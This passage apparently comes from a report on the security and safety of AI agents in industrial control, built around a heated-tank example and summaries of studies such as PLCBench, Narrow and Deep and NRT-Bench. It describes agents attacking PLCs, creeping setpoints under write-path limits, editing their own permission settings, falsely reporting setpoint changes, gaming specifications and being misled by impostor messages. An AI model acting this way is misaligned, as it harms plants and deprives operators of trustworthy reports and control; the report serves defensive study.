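The change may also have little effect on the process. Thirty seconds of unwanted heating at full power adds 1,500 kJ, which warms 1,000 litres by less than 0.4 °C, though the same heat would warm a smaller tank more.

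An attacker who changes a setpoint is more likely to have a lasting effect than one who switches the heater directly, because the PLC's logic works towards the new setpoint but would counteract the direct switching.

### PLCBench

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), published in August, measured how often AI agents could turn access to a PLC into a lasting physical effect. The agents acted as outside attackers, as Booz Allen's models did, except that they began with a PLC already within reach. Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to four simulated processes. Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and live process readings. It had to work out for itself how to communicate with the PLC and which values mattered.

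Each of five models attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. No run could exceed 100 actions or one hour. A run counted as a success only if the simulator's own record showed the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds. Of the 240 runs, 75 (31.3 per cent) succeeded.

| Model | Successful runs | Combinations with at least one success | Combinations with three successes |
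|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 16 of 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 of 48 (31.3%) | 10 of 16 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 of 48 (18.8%) | 4 of 16 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | 5 of 16 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 48 (10.4%) | 3 of 16 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 accounts for half of the successes, so the overall rate depends heavily on the choice of models. All five models tested are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

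In 98 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the PLC. Most of these failures involved the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. The agent could read data in the other 142 runs, and in 137 of them it also changed a value that the control loop used. In 62 of those 137, however, it then failed to hold the process in the harmful state.

| Process | Harmful state | When protection acts | Successes after a relevant write |
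|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | Above 85% | Level reaches 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heating | Above 130 °C | Above 135 °C | 20 of 36 |
| Level and temperature | Above 85% and above 60 °C | Level above 90%, or rising fast above 85% | 19 of 34 |
| Four linked tanks | Tank 3 above 85%, tank 4 at 45–60% | An upper tank above 95% | 11 of 33 |

The four linked tanks were the hardest because filling one affected the others. Three of the control programs also switched back from manual to automatic control after about three seconds, which could undo an agent's manual commands.

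In most of these cases, harm begins just below the threshold that triggers protection. In the example tank, spoilage similarly begins before the alarm triggers. Zhou and colleagues wrote the control programs and chose the goals, so the results do not measure how common such gaps are in real plants. The simulations also had no operators who might have noticed and intervened.

A plant's own agent would avoid much of the difficulty of reaching the PLC, because an MCP server gives it ready-made tools for doing so. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four controllers with a software PLC that used one common protocol, all 60 runs achieved a relevant write. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) reports a similar benefit from ready-made tools in 81 security tasks based on electrical substations. Agents with tools for the industrial protocols succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time, against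 58.1 per cent without them. In tasks that involved changing a simulated device, the tools raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 60.1 to 98.1 per cent.

More detailed process data also helped the attackers. In a matched comparison with 90 runs per condition, it raised the success rate after a relevant write from 44.2 to 64.0 per cent. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend separating access to detailed monitoring data from permission to write. The tank's agent needs both to do its job, so the separation would have to be between different agents or between the agent and its write path.

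PLCBench's success rates do not apply directly to an agent like the tank's. The researchers told their agents to cause harm, whereas an attacker would first have to mislead the tank's agent and then keep it working toward the attacker's goal.

### A bounded write path

A bounded write path is fixed software that checks every change an agent requests before passing it to the controller. The October 2026 study *Narrow and Deep* tested one on a working dry-room plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The software handles each command in this order:

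1. It checks that the tag is on the list allowed for the current run.
2. It checks that the value is within the permitted range.
3. It checks whether a person has written to the plant recently.
4. It applies absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits on change, and a waiting time between changes.
5. If the command passes, it writes the value and reads it back from the controller.
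6. It records the command, whether it accepted or refused it.

The third check keeps the agent from immediately undoing an operator's decision. For example, an operator might lower the tank's setpoint after finding that the thermometer reads too low. Without this check, the agent could raise the setpoint again a minute later because its plan still specified 70 °C.

Reading the value back confirms that the controller stored it, but the agent or an operator still has to watch the process to check that the temperature followed. A single reading would also miss the control logic overwriting the value later.

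In 14 live runs, the agents had a goal, such as raising the room's temperature by 0.6 °C, and permission to change one setpoint. They were not told which setpoint or what the limits were. The agents sent 61 commands to the write path, which rejected 25. Of those, 15 named the wrong setpoint, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the maximum step. The agents still reached their target in 12 runs.

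In 11 of the 15 wrong choices, the agent picked the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. These requests made engineering sense, but the agent had no permission to make them. The check on recent human writes blocked nothing because no person changed the plant during the runs. The study shows that the limits worked during ordinary use, but the researchers did not test whether they would withstand an attack.

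The independent record showed that in at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported setpoint changes it had not made. One agent reported five changes during a period of more than three hours in which it sent no commands, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. An investigator who relied on the agent's account would have looked for the effects of changes that never happened.

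### Keeping authority out of the model

In practice, Vyas and colleagues' rule that the model never has authority to execute an action means that the write path holds the control system's credentials and the model can only send requests to the write path. If the agent has another tool that can reach the PLC, such as a command line, it can bypass these limits.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs thin-film deposition equipment through a control application, which enforces what the agent may do. An interlock that blocks an action from the operators' panel also blocks it from the agent. Some rules, including limits on how fast the power may change, are project policy that the interlocks do not enforce, so they need another safeguard in case the agent ignores them.

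The plant also has to decide where to put its checks. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much information a check has and how hard it is to bypass. The application that hosts the model can examine the delivery order behind a request, but another program can bypass that application. A check closer to the equipment is harder to bypass, but it may receive only the number 79. The tank would benefit from both, with the host application checking the reason for a change and the write path checking its size.

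Limits on an agent are of little use if the agent can edit them. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) examines software that gives agents a tool for changing their own configuration. In the incident that prompted the study, a user asked an agent to create a file in a folder where it had no permission to write. The agent added the folder to its list of permitted locations and created the file.

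In tests with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 25 of 72 requests led to a forbidden change when nothing prevented it. Many of the requests asked for the change outright, but others only described a goal. For example, when a user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, the agent usually opened itself to the whole local network. At the tank, a user might similarly ask the agent to stop sending messages about refused setpoints, which the agent could do by widening the permitted range.

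Prompts gave partial protection. When the prompt listed the forbidden settings by name, the model made none of the changes that users requested by name. But when users described only a goal, it made forbidden changes in 10 of 36 trials, compared with 8 of 36 without the prompt. A prompt that described forbidden effects stopped the forbidden changes when users described only a goal, but did not reduce the changes that users requested by name.

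A check inside the configuration tool worked much better. Two models attempted a forbidden change in 65 of the 167 trials, and the check blocked every attempt. Hossain and Mahmud count attempts because a test in which no agent tries anything forbidden is weak evidence that the check works. They also warn that an agent with a command line could bypass the check by editing the configuration file directly. A plant should therefore keep the limits on a system that the agent cannot write to.

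### The tank under limits

Suppose the tank's write path allows steps of at most 2 °C, at least 15 minutes apart, and no more than 5 °C of change in any 60 minutes. The permitted range is still 60 to 80 °C. Starting at 70 °C, a misled agent could make these changes:

| Time | Change | New setpoint | Change in the past hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | +2 °C | 72 °C | 2 °C |
| 15 minutes | +2 °C | 74 °C | 4 °C |
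| 30 minutes | +1 °C | 75 °C | 5 °C |
| 45 minutes | None allowed | 75 °C | 5 °C |
| 60 minutes | +2 °C | 77 °C | 5 °C |
| 75 minutes | +2 °C | 79 °C | 5 °C |
| 90 minutes | +1 °C | 80 °C | 5 °C |

At 60 minutes, the first change drops out of the hourly total, allowing another. The heater warms the product by 2 °C in less than three minutes, so the product passes 78 °C soon after the change at 75 minutes. Neither the alarm nor the safety trip activates at any point, because even 80 °C is five degrees below the alarm threshold. If the hourly total reset on the clock hour instead, the agent could reach 79 °C in as little as 60 minutes.

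The limits provide some protection. A single mistaken write now moves the product to 72 °C, which does no harm. Spoiling the batch takes five writes and more than 75 minutes, instead of one write and about 11 minutes. An operator who checks the setpoint every half hour has a good chance of noticing the rise, but if nobody checks, the limits only delay the loss.

A cumulative limit would close this gap but could stop useful work. If the agent could move the setpoint no more than 3 °C from its starting value, it could not go above 73 °C, but it also could not let the tank cool to 62 °C and reheat it later to save energy. Capping the setpoint at 77 °C would protect this product and allow the energy-saving plan. If the tank also holds products that spoil at lower temperatures, the cap could come from each batch's approval record.

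The limits offer no protection against false readings or, unless the PLC itself enforces them, against an intruder who writes to it directly.

Limits can prevent the agent from correcting a mistake. Suppose the agent raises the setpoint to 79 °C at 75 minutes and detects the error a minute later, just before the product spoils. If the limits also apply to decreases, it has to wait until 90 minutes and can then lower the setpoint by only 1 °C. For this tank, where only overheating spoils the product, the write path should let the agent return the setpoint to 70 °C at any time.

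## Harmful actions without an attacker

The tank's agent could also request 79 °C because it misjudged its job, without anyone misleading it. Investigators would then find no hostile text, false reading or intruder.

### Misread instructions and invented facts

Suppose the agent has let the tank cool to 62 °C to save energy, and the operator types "bring it up ten degrees before the drums arrive". The operator means 72 °C. By the time the agent acts, it has already reheated the tank to 70 °C, so it adds ten degrees and requests 80 °C. The request goes through because 80 °C is within the permitted range, and the batch spoils. The host application could prevent this by showing the operator the resulting setpoint before the agent sends it.

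An agent can also act on a plant state that is outdated or that it has made up. Suppose the previous product tolerated 80 °C and the agent held it at 79 °C. If the agent takes the product's name from an old note in its memory, it will leave the setpoint at 79 °C for the new batch. Or it may report that it has lowered the setpoint to 70 °C without sending the command.

The dry-room agents in *Narrow and Deep* made this second mistake: they falsely reported setpoint changes, and they made other unsupported claims as well. With the model GLM-5.2, between 24 and 68 per cent of the factual claims in a run had no support in the prompt or tool results of that turn. The share was 4 to 19 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that scored the claims, but the other gave very similar scores. Twice, GLM-5.2 saw that a setpoint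 had not changed and attributed the difference to the plant.

Two measures seemed to reduce unsupported claims. Every prompt included current readings, and the agent was asked again when it answered without using a tool. In the two runs with these measures, 31 to 38 per cent of claims lacked support, against 47 to 59 per cent in comparable runs without them. The runs with the measures were also shorter, which may explain some of the improvement.

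### Meeting the goal but not its purpose

The tank's agent has the goal of heating the product to 70 °C by two o'clock with as little energy as possible. It could reach 70 °C on time and then immediately lower the setpoint to 60 °C, so that the product cools while the robot is still filling drums. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, because the agent meets the goal as written without doing what the engineer intended.

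*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping forms. In the first, as here, the objective is flawed and the engineer has to rewrite it, for example by adding "until the last drum is full". In the second, the objective is reasonable but the surroundings leave a loophole. If the tank had a backup heater that the energy meter did not cover, the agent could appear to save energy by using that heater. The engineer could then keep the objective but would have to fix the meter so that it covered the backup heater.

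Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested how often models game their specifications in eight settings, none of them industrial. In a sales task, for example, the model could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so a plant that buys an agent now cannot infer much from the exact rates.

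The data-entry setting is probably the closest to plant work. The model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Some models invented an answer, exploiting an automatic check that tested only whether an answer was present and in the right format. An agent that fills in batch records could likewise invent a missing temperature reading.

Reinforcement learning intended to improve reasoning appears to be one cause of specification gaming. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with this training gamed the specification 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version without it. Letting a model report that it could not finish the task, or telling it not to exploit a particular loophole, substantially reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. The tank's agent should at least have a way to report that the batch will be late.

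### OperAItor

An agent that understands its goal and has accurate readings can still choose a harmful remedy. Suppose the tank's stirrer stops and cooler liquid settles around the thermometer near the bottom. The reading falls to 66 °C, and the agent raises the setpoint to 79 °C to compensate. The liquid higher up is already hotter than the reading, so the extra heating spoils it. The same change might have helped if a weak heater had caused the drop.

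*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, November 2026) studied such decisions in a simulated chemical plant. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone from the leftover isopropanol. Eight control loops keep the plant steady, and eleven interlocks protect it. Six of the interlocks stop the whole plant when triggered.

The agent's task is to keep the plant running after a fault. It receives readings, alarms, a ranked list of suspected faults and information about the equipment involved. It can propose up to three commands, such as changing a setpoint, cutting production or starting a standby pump. It cannot change or bypass the interlocks.

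The 20 scenarios included failed pumps, leaks, lost cooling and a biased pressure sensor, alone or in combination. Without an agent, 18 ended in a plant stop. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking the agent's proposals:

- **No check**, except that the command had to be one the plant could carry out.
- **A language-model judge.** A second call to the same model reviewed the proposal against written criteria.
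- **Simulation.** A copy of the plant ran for 30 minutes with the proposed action and without it. If no proposal restored normal operation, the software could still apply the best one that improved on doing nothing.
- **Rules.** Fixed software checked that the agent cited real evidence, identified the hazard, had the necessary authority and followed the procedure.
- **Rules and simulation.** The software also rejected actions that would cross a protective limit or lose much of the safety margin.

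After a rejection, the agent received the reasons and could try again, up to four proposals in all. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. For the first results column, the agent could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. For the other columns, it did so only after new events such as a serious alarm.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
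|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

No single check was best throughout. The judge increased the number of stops in two columns and reduced it in one. With repeated decisions, it approved some actions that preceded shutdowns and rejected others that could have helped. A judge that runs on the same model as the agent may also make the same mistakes.

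The rules helped Llama most, and apparently did more than block bad actions. When a single pump failed, the unchecked Llama agent did nothing, whereas with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The requirement to document each action, or the feedback after a rejection, may have steered the model towards a useful command.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. The simulation also had an exact copy of the plant, which no real plant has, and there were still between 5 and 12 stops. Some of these were probably unavoidable, because a separate analysis found that in four scenarios with lost cooling, no single permitted action would keep the plant within its limits. The agent's best choice in those scenarios was to call for help.

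Even the unchecked agents prevented many of the stops that would occur if nobody responded to the fault. This comparison does not show whether the agents would do better than trained operators.

The simulated plant also paused while the agent decided. An unchecked decision by GPT-5 nano took about eight seconds, but one by Mistral 7B with simulation took 405 seconds on average. One of the pump failures stops the plant about seven minutes after it begins and takes about two minutes to detect, so a 405-second decision would come too late. In the example tank, 405 seconds of full heating raises the temperature by almost five degrees. *From Detection to Action* (2026) likewise warns that a plausible action can be unsafe in a process plant if taken late.

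### The leaking drum

In one OperAItor scenario, a leak develops in the reflux drum, the vessel that collects condensed vapour from the top of the column. Part of the liquid returns to the column as reflux, which cools the top, and the rest leaves as product. The amount of liquid in the drum, *M*, changes at the rate

d*M*/d*t* = *C* − *R* − *D* − *L*

where *C* is the flow of condensed vapour, *R* the reflux, *D* the product and *L* the leak. In normal operation, *R* is 80 kilomoles an hour and *D* is 73.2, so *C* has to be 153.2 to keep the level steady. The leak removes another 100.

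The level controller responds by cutting the product flow. Even if it cuts *D* to zero and the other flows stay the same, the drum still loses a net 80 + 100 − 153.2 = 26.8 kilomoles an hour. Without an agent, the low-level interlock stops the plant about 36 minutes after the leak begins.

GPT-5 nano, working without a check, lowered the drum's level setpoint. As a result, the controller drew off more product, and the plant stopped only about 13 minutes after the leak began.

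A wrong diagnosis probably does not explain this. In a separate test on the same 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano always included at least one true fault among its top three suspects. The leak was the only fault in this scenario, so the model must have listed it there. The action may have looked reasonable because lowering the target closes the gap between the target and the falling level.

A bounded write path would probably have allowed the change, because the setpoint was within its permitted range. Because of the simulation, the agent instead cut production and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. A hotter top needs less reflux, so more liquid stayed in the drum, and the plant kept running until the scenario's leak ended. With the product flow at zero and condensation unchanged, cutting reflux by about a third would balance the drum.

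Giving the agent more information did not reliably fix its judgement. Vyas and Mercangöz retested six scenarios the agent had failed, giving GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini extra descriptions of the process. Both models still proposed more reflux in several trials while the drum was draining, which would have emptied it faster.

The damage can also appear later and in a different part of the plant. In another scenario, the reactor's hydrogen vent lost capacity, and an unchecked agent repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint. The plant kept running through the fault, but the reflux drum then ran low, and the plant stopped nearly 50 minutes after the vent had recovered. An engineer who looked only at the drum might not connect the stop to the agent's earlier changes to the reactor.

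### An agent that restarts the process

An agent can also disrupt a plant while trying to protect it from intruders. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) built a defensive agent for a small emulated network with three operator and engineering computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning and is not a language model. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of packets sent between different parts of the network. It uses these to estimate how far an intruder has got, then chooses whether to wait, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything.

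A reset reboots the equipment and changes its address and login details, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt production. Le and Stadler assigned a penalty of 2 units for resetting a computer, 3 for resetting a process, and 10 for every 30-second period that a process corrupted by an intruder goes without a reset.

A false alarm that resets a healthy process therefore costs 3. If *p* is the probability that the process is corrupted and *n* is the number of periods for which the corruption would otherwise last, a reset is worthwhile when

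10*np* > 3

For a single period, *p* has to exceed 30 per cent. For ten periods, or five minutes, it has to exceed only 3 per cent, ignoring the option of waiting for more evidence. At that threshold, it can make sense to restart a process that is almost certainly healthy.

The best version of the agent had total costs close to those of an idealised agent that could see everything the intruder did. Le and Stadler do not report how often it restarted a healthy process, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that this version also relies on a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real plant might not have.

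In Le and Stadler's model, a reset also has the same cost whatever the process is doing, takes effect at once and always restores normal operation. Restarting the example tank's controller might only delay a batch, but restarting a reactor's controller during emergency cooling could be dangerous. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet taken operational safety into account.

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured false alerts, though on an office-style network of 37 virtual machines. With simulated users but no attacker, the system had an average 3.3 per cent chance of a false alert for each type of attack step in each time step. At one time step every 30 seconds, this is about eight false alerts per type in two hours. Without simulated users, the chance was 1.7 per cent.

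The agents could shut down computers or cut them off from other parts of the network. The table gives the average total cost of the attack and the defence in two-hour tests with simulated users. One attacker headed straight for a payroll machine, and the other explored more widely.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
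| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to smaller losses than using any of the agents. About 89 per cent of the trained agent's losses came from its own defensive actions rather than the attack. Training with false and missed alerts helped considerably. People did far better than any agent against the exploring attacker, but only five took part.

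The results depend on Nyberg and colleagues' choice to penalize shutting down computers heavily. That seems reasonable for a plant. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that false positives in power grids and water treatment can disrupt operations about as much as attacks do.

### Safety problem or security threat

People disagree about whether such failures are security threats when nobody has attacked the plant. The narrower view is that a threat requires an adversary, and the main argument for it is that accidents and attacks follow different statistics. If two thermometers each fail independently on one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can alter both, because the attacker will do so on the same day. The remedies also differ, since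 a password does not improve an agent's judgement.

Several governments have taken a broader view that counts an agent's own behaviour among the risks. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). A summary by the US National Security Agency lists specification gaming and misaligned goals alongside excessive privileges and insecure design. *Joint Guidance*, a summary by New Zealand's cybersecurity agency (NCSC-NZ), separates the two kinds of risk slightly, mentioning threats and vulnerabilities first and then risks from the agents' behaviour. The guidance covers IT, not industrial plants.

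An AI agent can cause the same damage with or without an attacker. This alone is a weak argument for counting both cases as security threats, because lightning can also stop a plant and few people would call it a security threat.

A better argument is that an attacker can provoke the failure. Someone who knew how GPT-5 nano responded to a leaking drum could falsify the level reading so that the agent drains the drum. An intruder who could not reach Le and Stadler's water tanks might still send enough suspicious traffic to make the agent restart them. Le and Stadler did not test this, but Nyberg and colleagues warn that automated defenders may give attackers new opportunities.

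In practice, plant staff may not know the cause for hours. The log looks the same whether or not someone misled the agent, so the first people to respond have to stop the agent, save its records and look for an intruder in either case.

The narrower view is more useful for estimating how often incidents will happen, and the broader one for deciding what to protect and how to respond. An agent's misjudgement should count as a security vulnerability once an outsider can create the conditions for it, even if every known case was an accident. Not all published threat classifications use this criterion.

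### What functional safety assumes

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems such as the tank's trip. Its methods work best when engineers know how equipment can fail and roughly how often. Suppose a trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. The average probability that it will not work when needed is approximately

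*λT*/2 = 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005

where *λ* is the yearly rate of hidden faults and *T* is the time between tests in years. The trip would therefore fail about once in every 200 times the plant needed it.

Nobody has a comparable *λ* for a language model that proposes setpoints. Its failure rate may depend on the wording of the request, the state of the plant and the version of the model. Vyas and colleagues similarly distinguish faults that designers anticipated, for which conventional methods provide certified responses, from unanticipated faults, for which no recovery plan exists. They think language models might help with unanticipated faults, but warn that the models may invent component names or ignore equipment limits.

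One recommendation is for the plant to record the exact model version with every decision and replay a set of past faults whenever the model changes. The plant would accept the new version only if its proposals still passed the validator. This test can catch a model that has become worse at familiar problems, but it can't detect failures that would occur only in situations nobody has recorded.

The trip still limits the damage, whatever mistake the agent makes, but the risk of overheating also depends on how often the plant needs the trip. If equipment faults heat the tank to 95 °C once every ten years, a trip that fails one time in 200 will let it overheat about once in 2,000 years. An agent with wider permissions that caused the same situation once a year would raise this to about once in 200 years, even with an equally reliable trip. A plant should therefore investigate every trip that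 its agent causes, including those that work correctly.

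## Operators, approvals and impersonation in the control room

A plant can require its agent to get an operator's approval before any important change, so that a person can stop a mistake well before the safety trip has to. At the tank, this works only if the operator refuses 79 °C. In experiments with office tasks and simulated plants, people often accept a bad request or a wrong diagnosis, even when they have the information to reject it.

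### Too many requests

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests with little thought after seeing many like them. If the tank's agent asks for approval 40 times in a shift and the first 39 requests are sensible, the operator has little reason to study the 40th. Some people stop the requests altogether, as the engineer in the WinCC demonstration did by clicking "always accept".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. Poor review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted without asking, and some users had chosen this to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. Such reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is.

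A long record of approvals is also a poor guide to what an operator wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which covers software practitioners, points out that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An agent that used such a record to learn when to stop asking might be learning from approvals the operator gave while tired. Refusals can fail too. One practitioner refused several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach.

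Asking people for fewer approvals does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 actions and approved 40.3 per cent of the excessive ones. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions, and the participants decided on the other ten. They approved 46.1 per cent of the excessive ones.

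Each session took only about 11 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the end of a 12-hour shift. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. In the first group, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked for that.

### What the approver sees

An approval prompt that reads "change setpoint to 79 °C, permitted range 60 to 80 °C" is accurate but omits the spoilage limit. The agent could add an explanation, but if it has been misled, it may repeat the false information to the operator. It may also be wrong about its own actions, like the dry-room agents that reported setpoint changes they had never made.

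People are bad at noticing when an agent deceives them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the attack and 2.7 per cent identified it correctly, although 75.3 per cent were confident they could notice AI risks. Technical experts were often more susceptible than others, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

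An approval prompt can instead draw on a record that the agent does not control. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about office tasks. Half of the requests were unsafe. In a typical unsafe request, the agent asked to send a file to an approved recipient after filling the file with data the user had said not to share. The tank's agent could do much the same by changing the recipe and then asking for a setpoint that matches it.

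Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

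The statement of consequences was based on the agent's recorded tool calls, not the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the statement is uncertain. After adjustment, the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the full log or the statement.

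An operator at a real plant might do worse than these volunteers. Someone who knows that bad requests are common will look for them, whereas an operator may go months without seeing one.

### Too little time

At 33 seconds each, 40 requests would take an operator about 22 minutes per shift, which seems manageable. This is harder during a fault, when the agent's requests compete with alarms. Full heating spoils the tank's batch in 11 minutes, which is enough time for 20 decisions only if the operator has nothing else to do.

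*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied alarm load in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, and the analysis covers 87 of them. One group had ordinary alarms, and a second had a system that filtered out less important ones. A third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

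Two of the three scenarios involved pressure problems with few alarms. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Filtering the alarms reduced errors only in this third scenario. The evidence for that reduction is modest, because the researchers compared the two groups on 31 measures and did not report correcting for chance findings.

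The AI system helped people react faster and recover sooner in the two simpler scenarios. In the alarm flood, its only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms. It did not significantly reduce the error rate in any scenario. A plant that buys an AI assistant for emergencies should therefore test it under emergency conditions, since good results in simpler situations may not carry over.

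### Trust after long good service

Operators have good reason to trust an agent that has been right for months, which makes its first serious mistake harder to catch. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured it in 56 engineering students supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule.

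The students first trained for several hours to diagnose faults by hand. Three groups of 14 then each received an automated aid that diagnosed every fault, and two of these aids also planned or carried out the repair. A fourth group worked without an aid. The researchers warned the aided groups that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one.

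In each aided group, between 36 and 50 per cent of students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The differences between the three aids were too small to show whether more automation makes the bias worse.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that the operator compared the readings with the agent's advice.

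The aid was still useful overall. Students without it got about 9 per cent of diagnoses wrong, while those with it got almost none wrong as long as the aid was right. If people follow 43 per cent of its mistakes, as they did on average, the aid reduces errors unless it is wrong more than about one time in five:

0.43*q* = 0.09, so *q* ≈ 0.21

where *q* is the share of diagnoses that the aid gets wrong. This estimate assumes that people would go on following mistakes at the same rate after they had noticed a few. It also offers little comfort against an attacker, who can wait for the moment when one wrong diagnosis does the most damage.

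The figure was even higher in an earlier experiment with a similar simulation. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that 74 per cent of 23 students followed a false diagnosis. In this experiment, most of them had not checked all the relevant readings.

Real operators have more experience than students, which probably helps but is unlikely to solve the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that experts and novices both become complacent, and very reliable systems make this more likely. The clearest numbers on experience come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment where 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent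 among very experienced ones.

*Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* reports that people examined less information when an automated fault diagnosis came with a high stated confidence, and were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The tank's agent should not show the operator a confidence figure such as 95 per cent unless someone has compared such figures with how often the agent has been right.

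### Posing as someone the agent obeys

An impostor can also message the agent directly. Suppose someone posing as the shift manager asks the tank's agent to hold the batch at 79 °C for a customer trial. A human operator might notice that the manager doesn't write like that, or phone to check. The agent has only the text, unless the plant has given it another way to verify the sender. An impostor could also pose as a regulator and claim that a new rule requires the change, or as a vendor and report that the thermometer reads nine degrees high.

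*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) tested such attacks on a simulated nuclear plant. Five agents ran the plant: a senior reactor operator in command, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator limited to minor actions, and a safety advisor who reviewed decisions. In each run, a single language model played all five roles.

The attacker could send messages through four channels:

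| Channel | Attacker's position | Typical message |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outsider | Regulatory notice, public inquiry or work request |
| B | Impostor posing as management or maintenance staff | Internal instruction |
| C | Compromised supplier | Vendor advisory or draft change to a procedure |
| D | Compromised auxiliary agent | Advice that the operators may consult |

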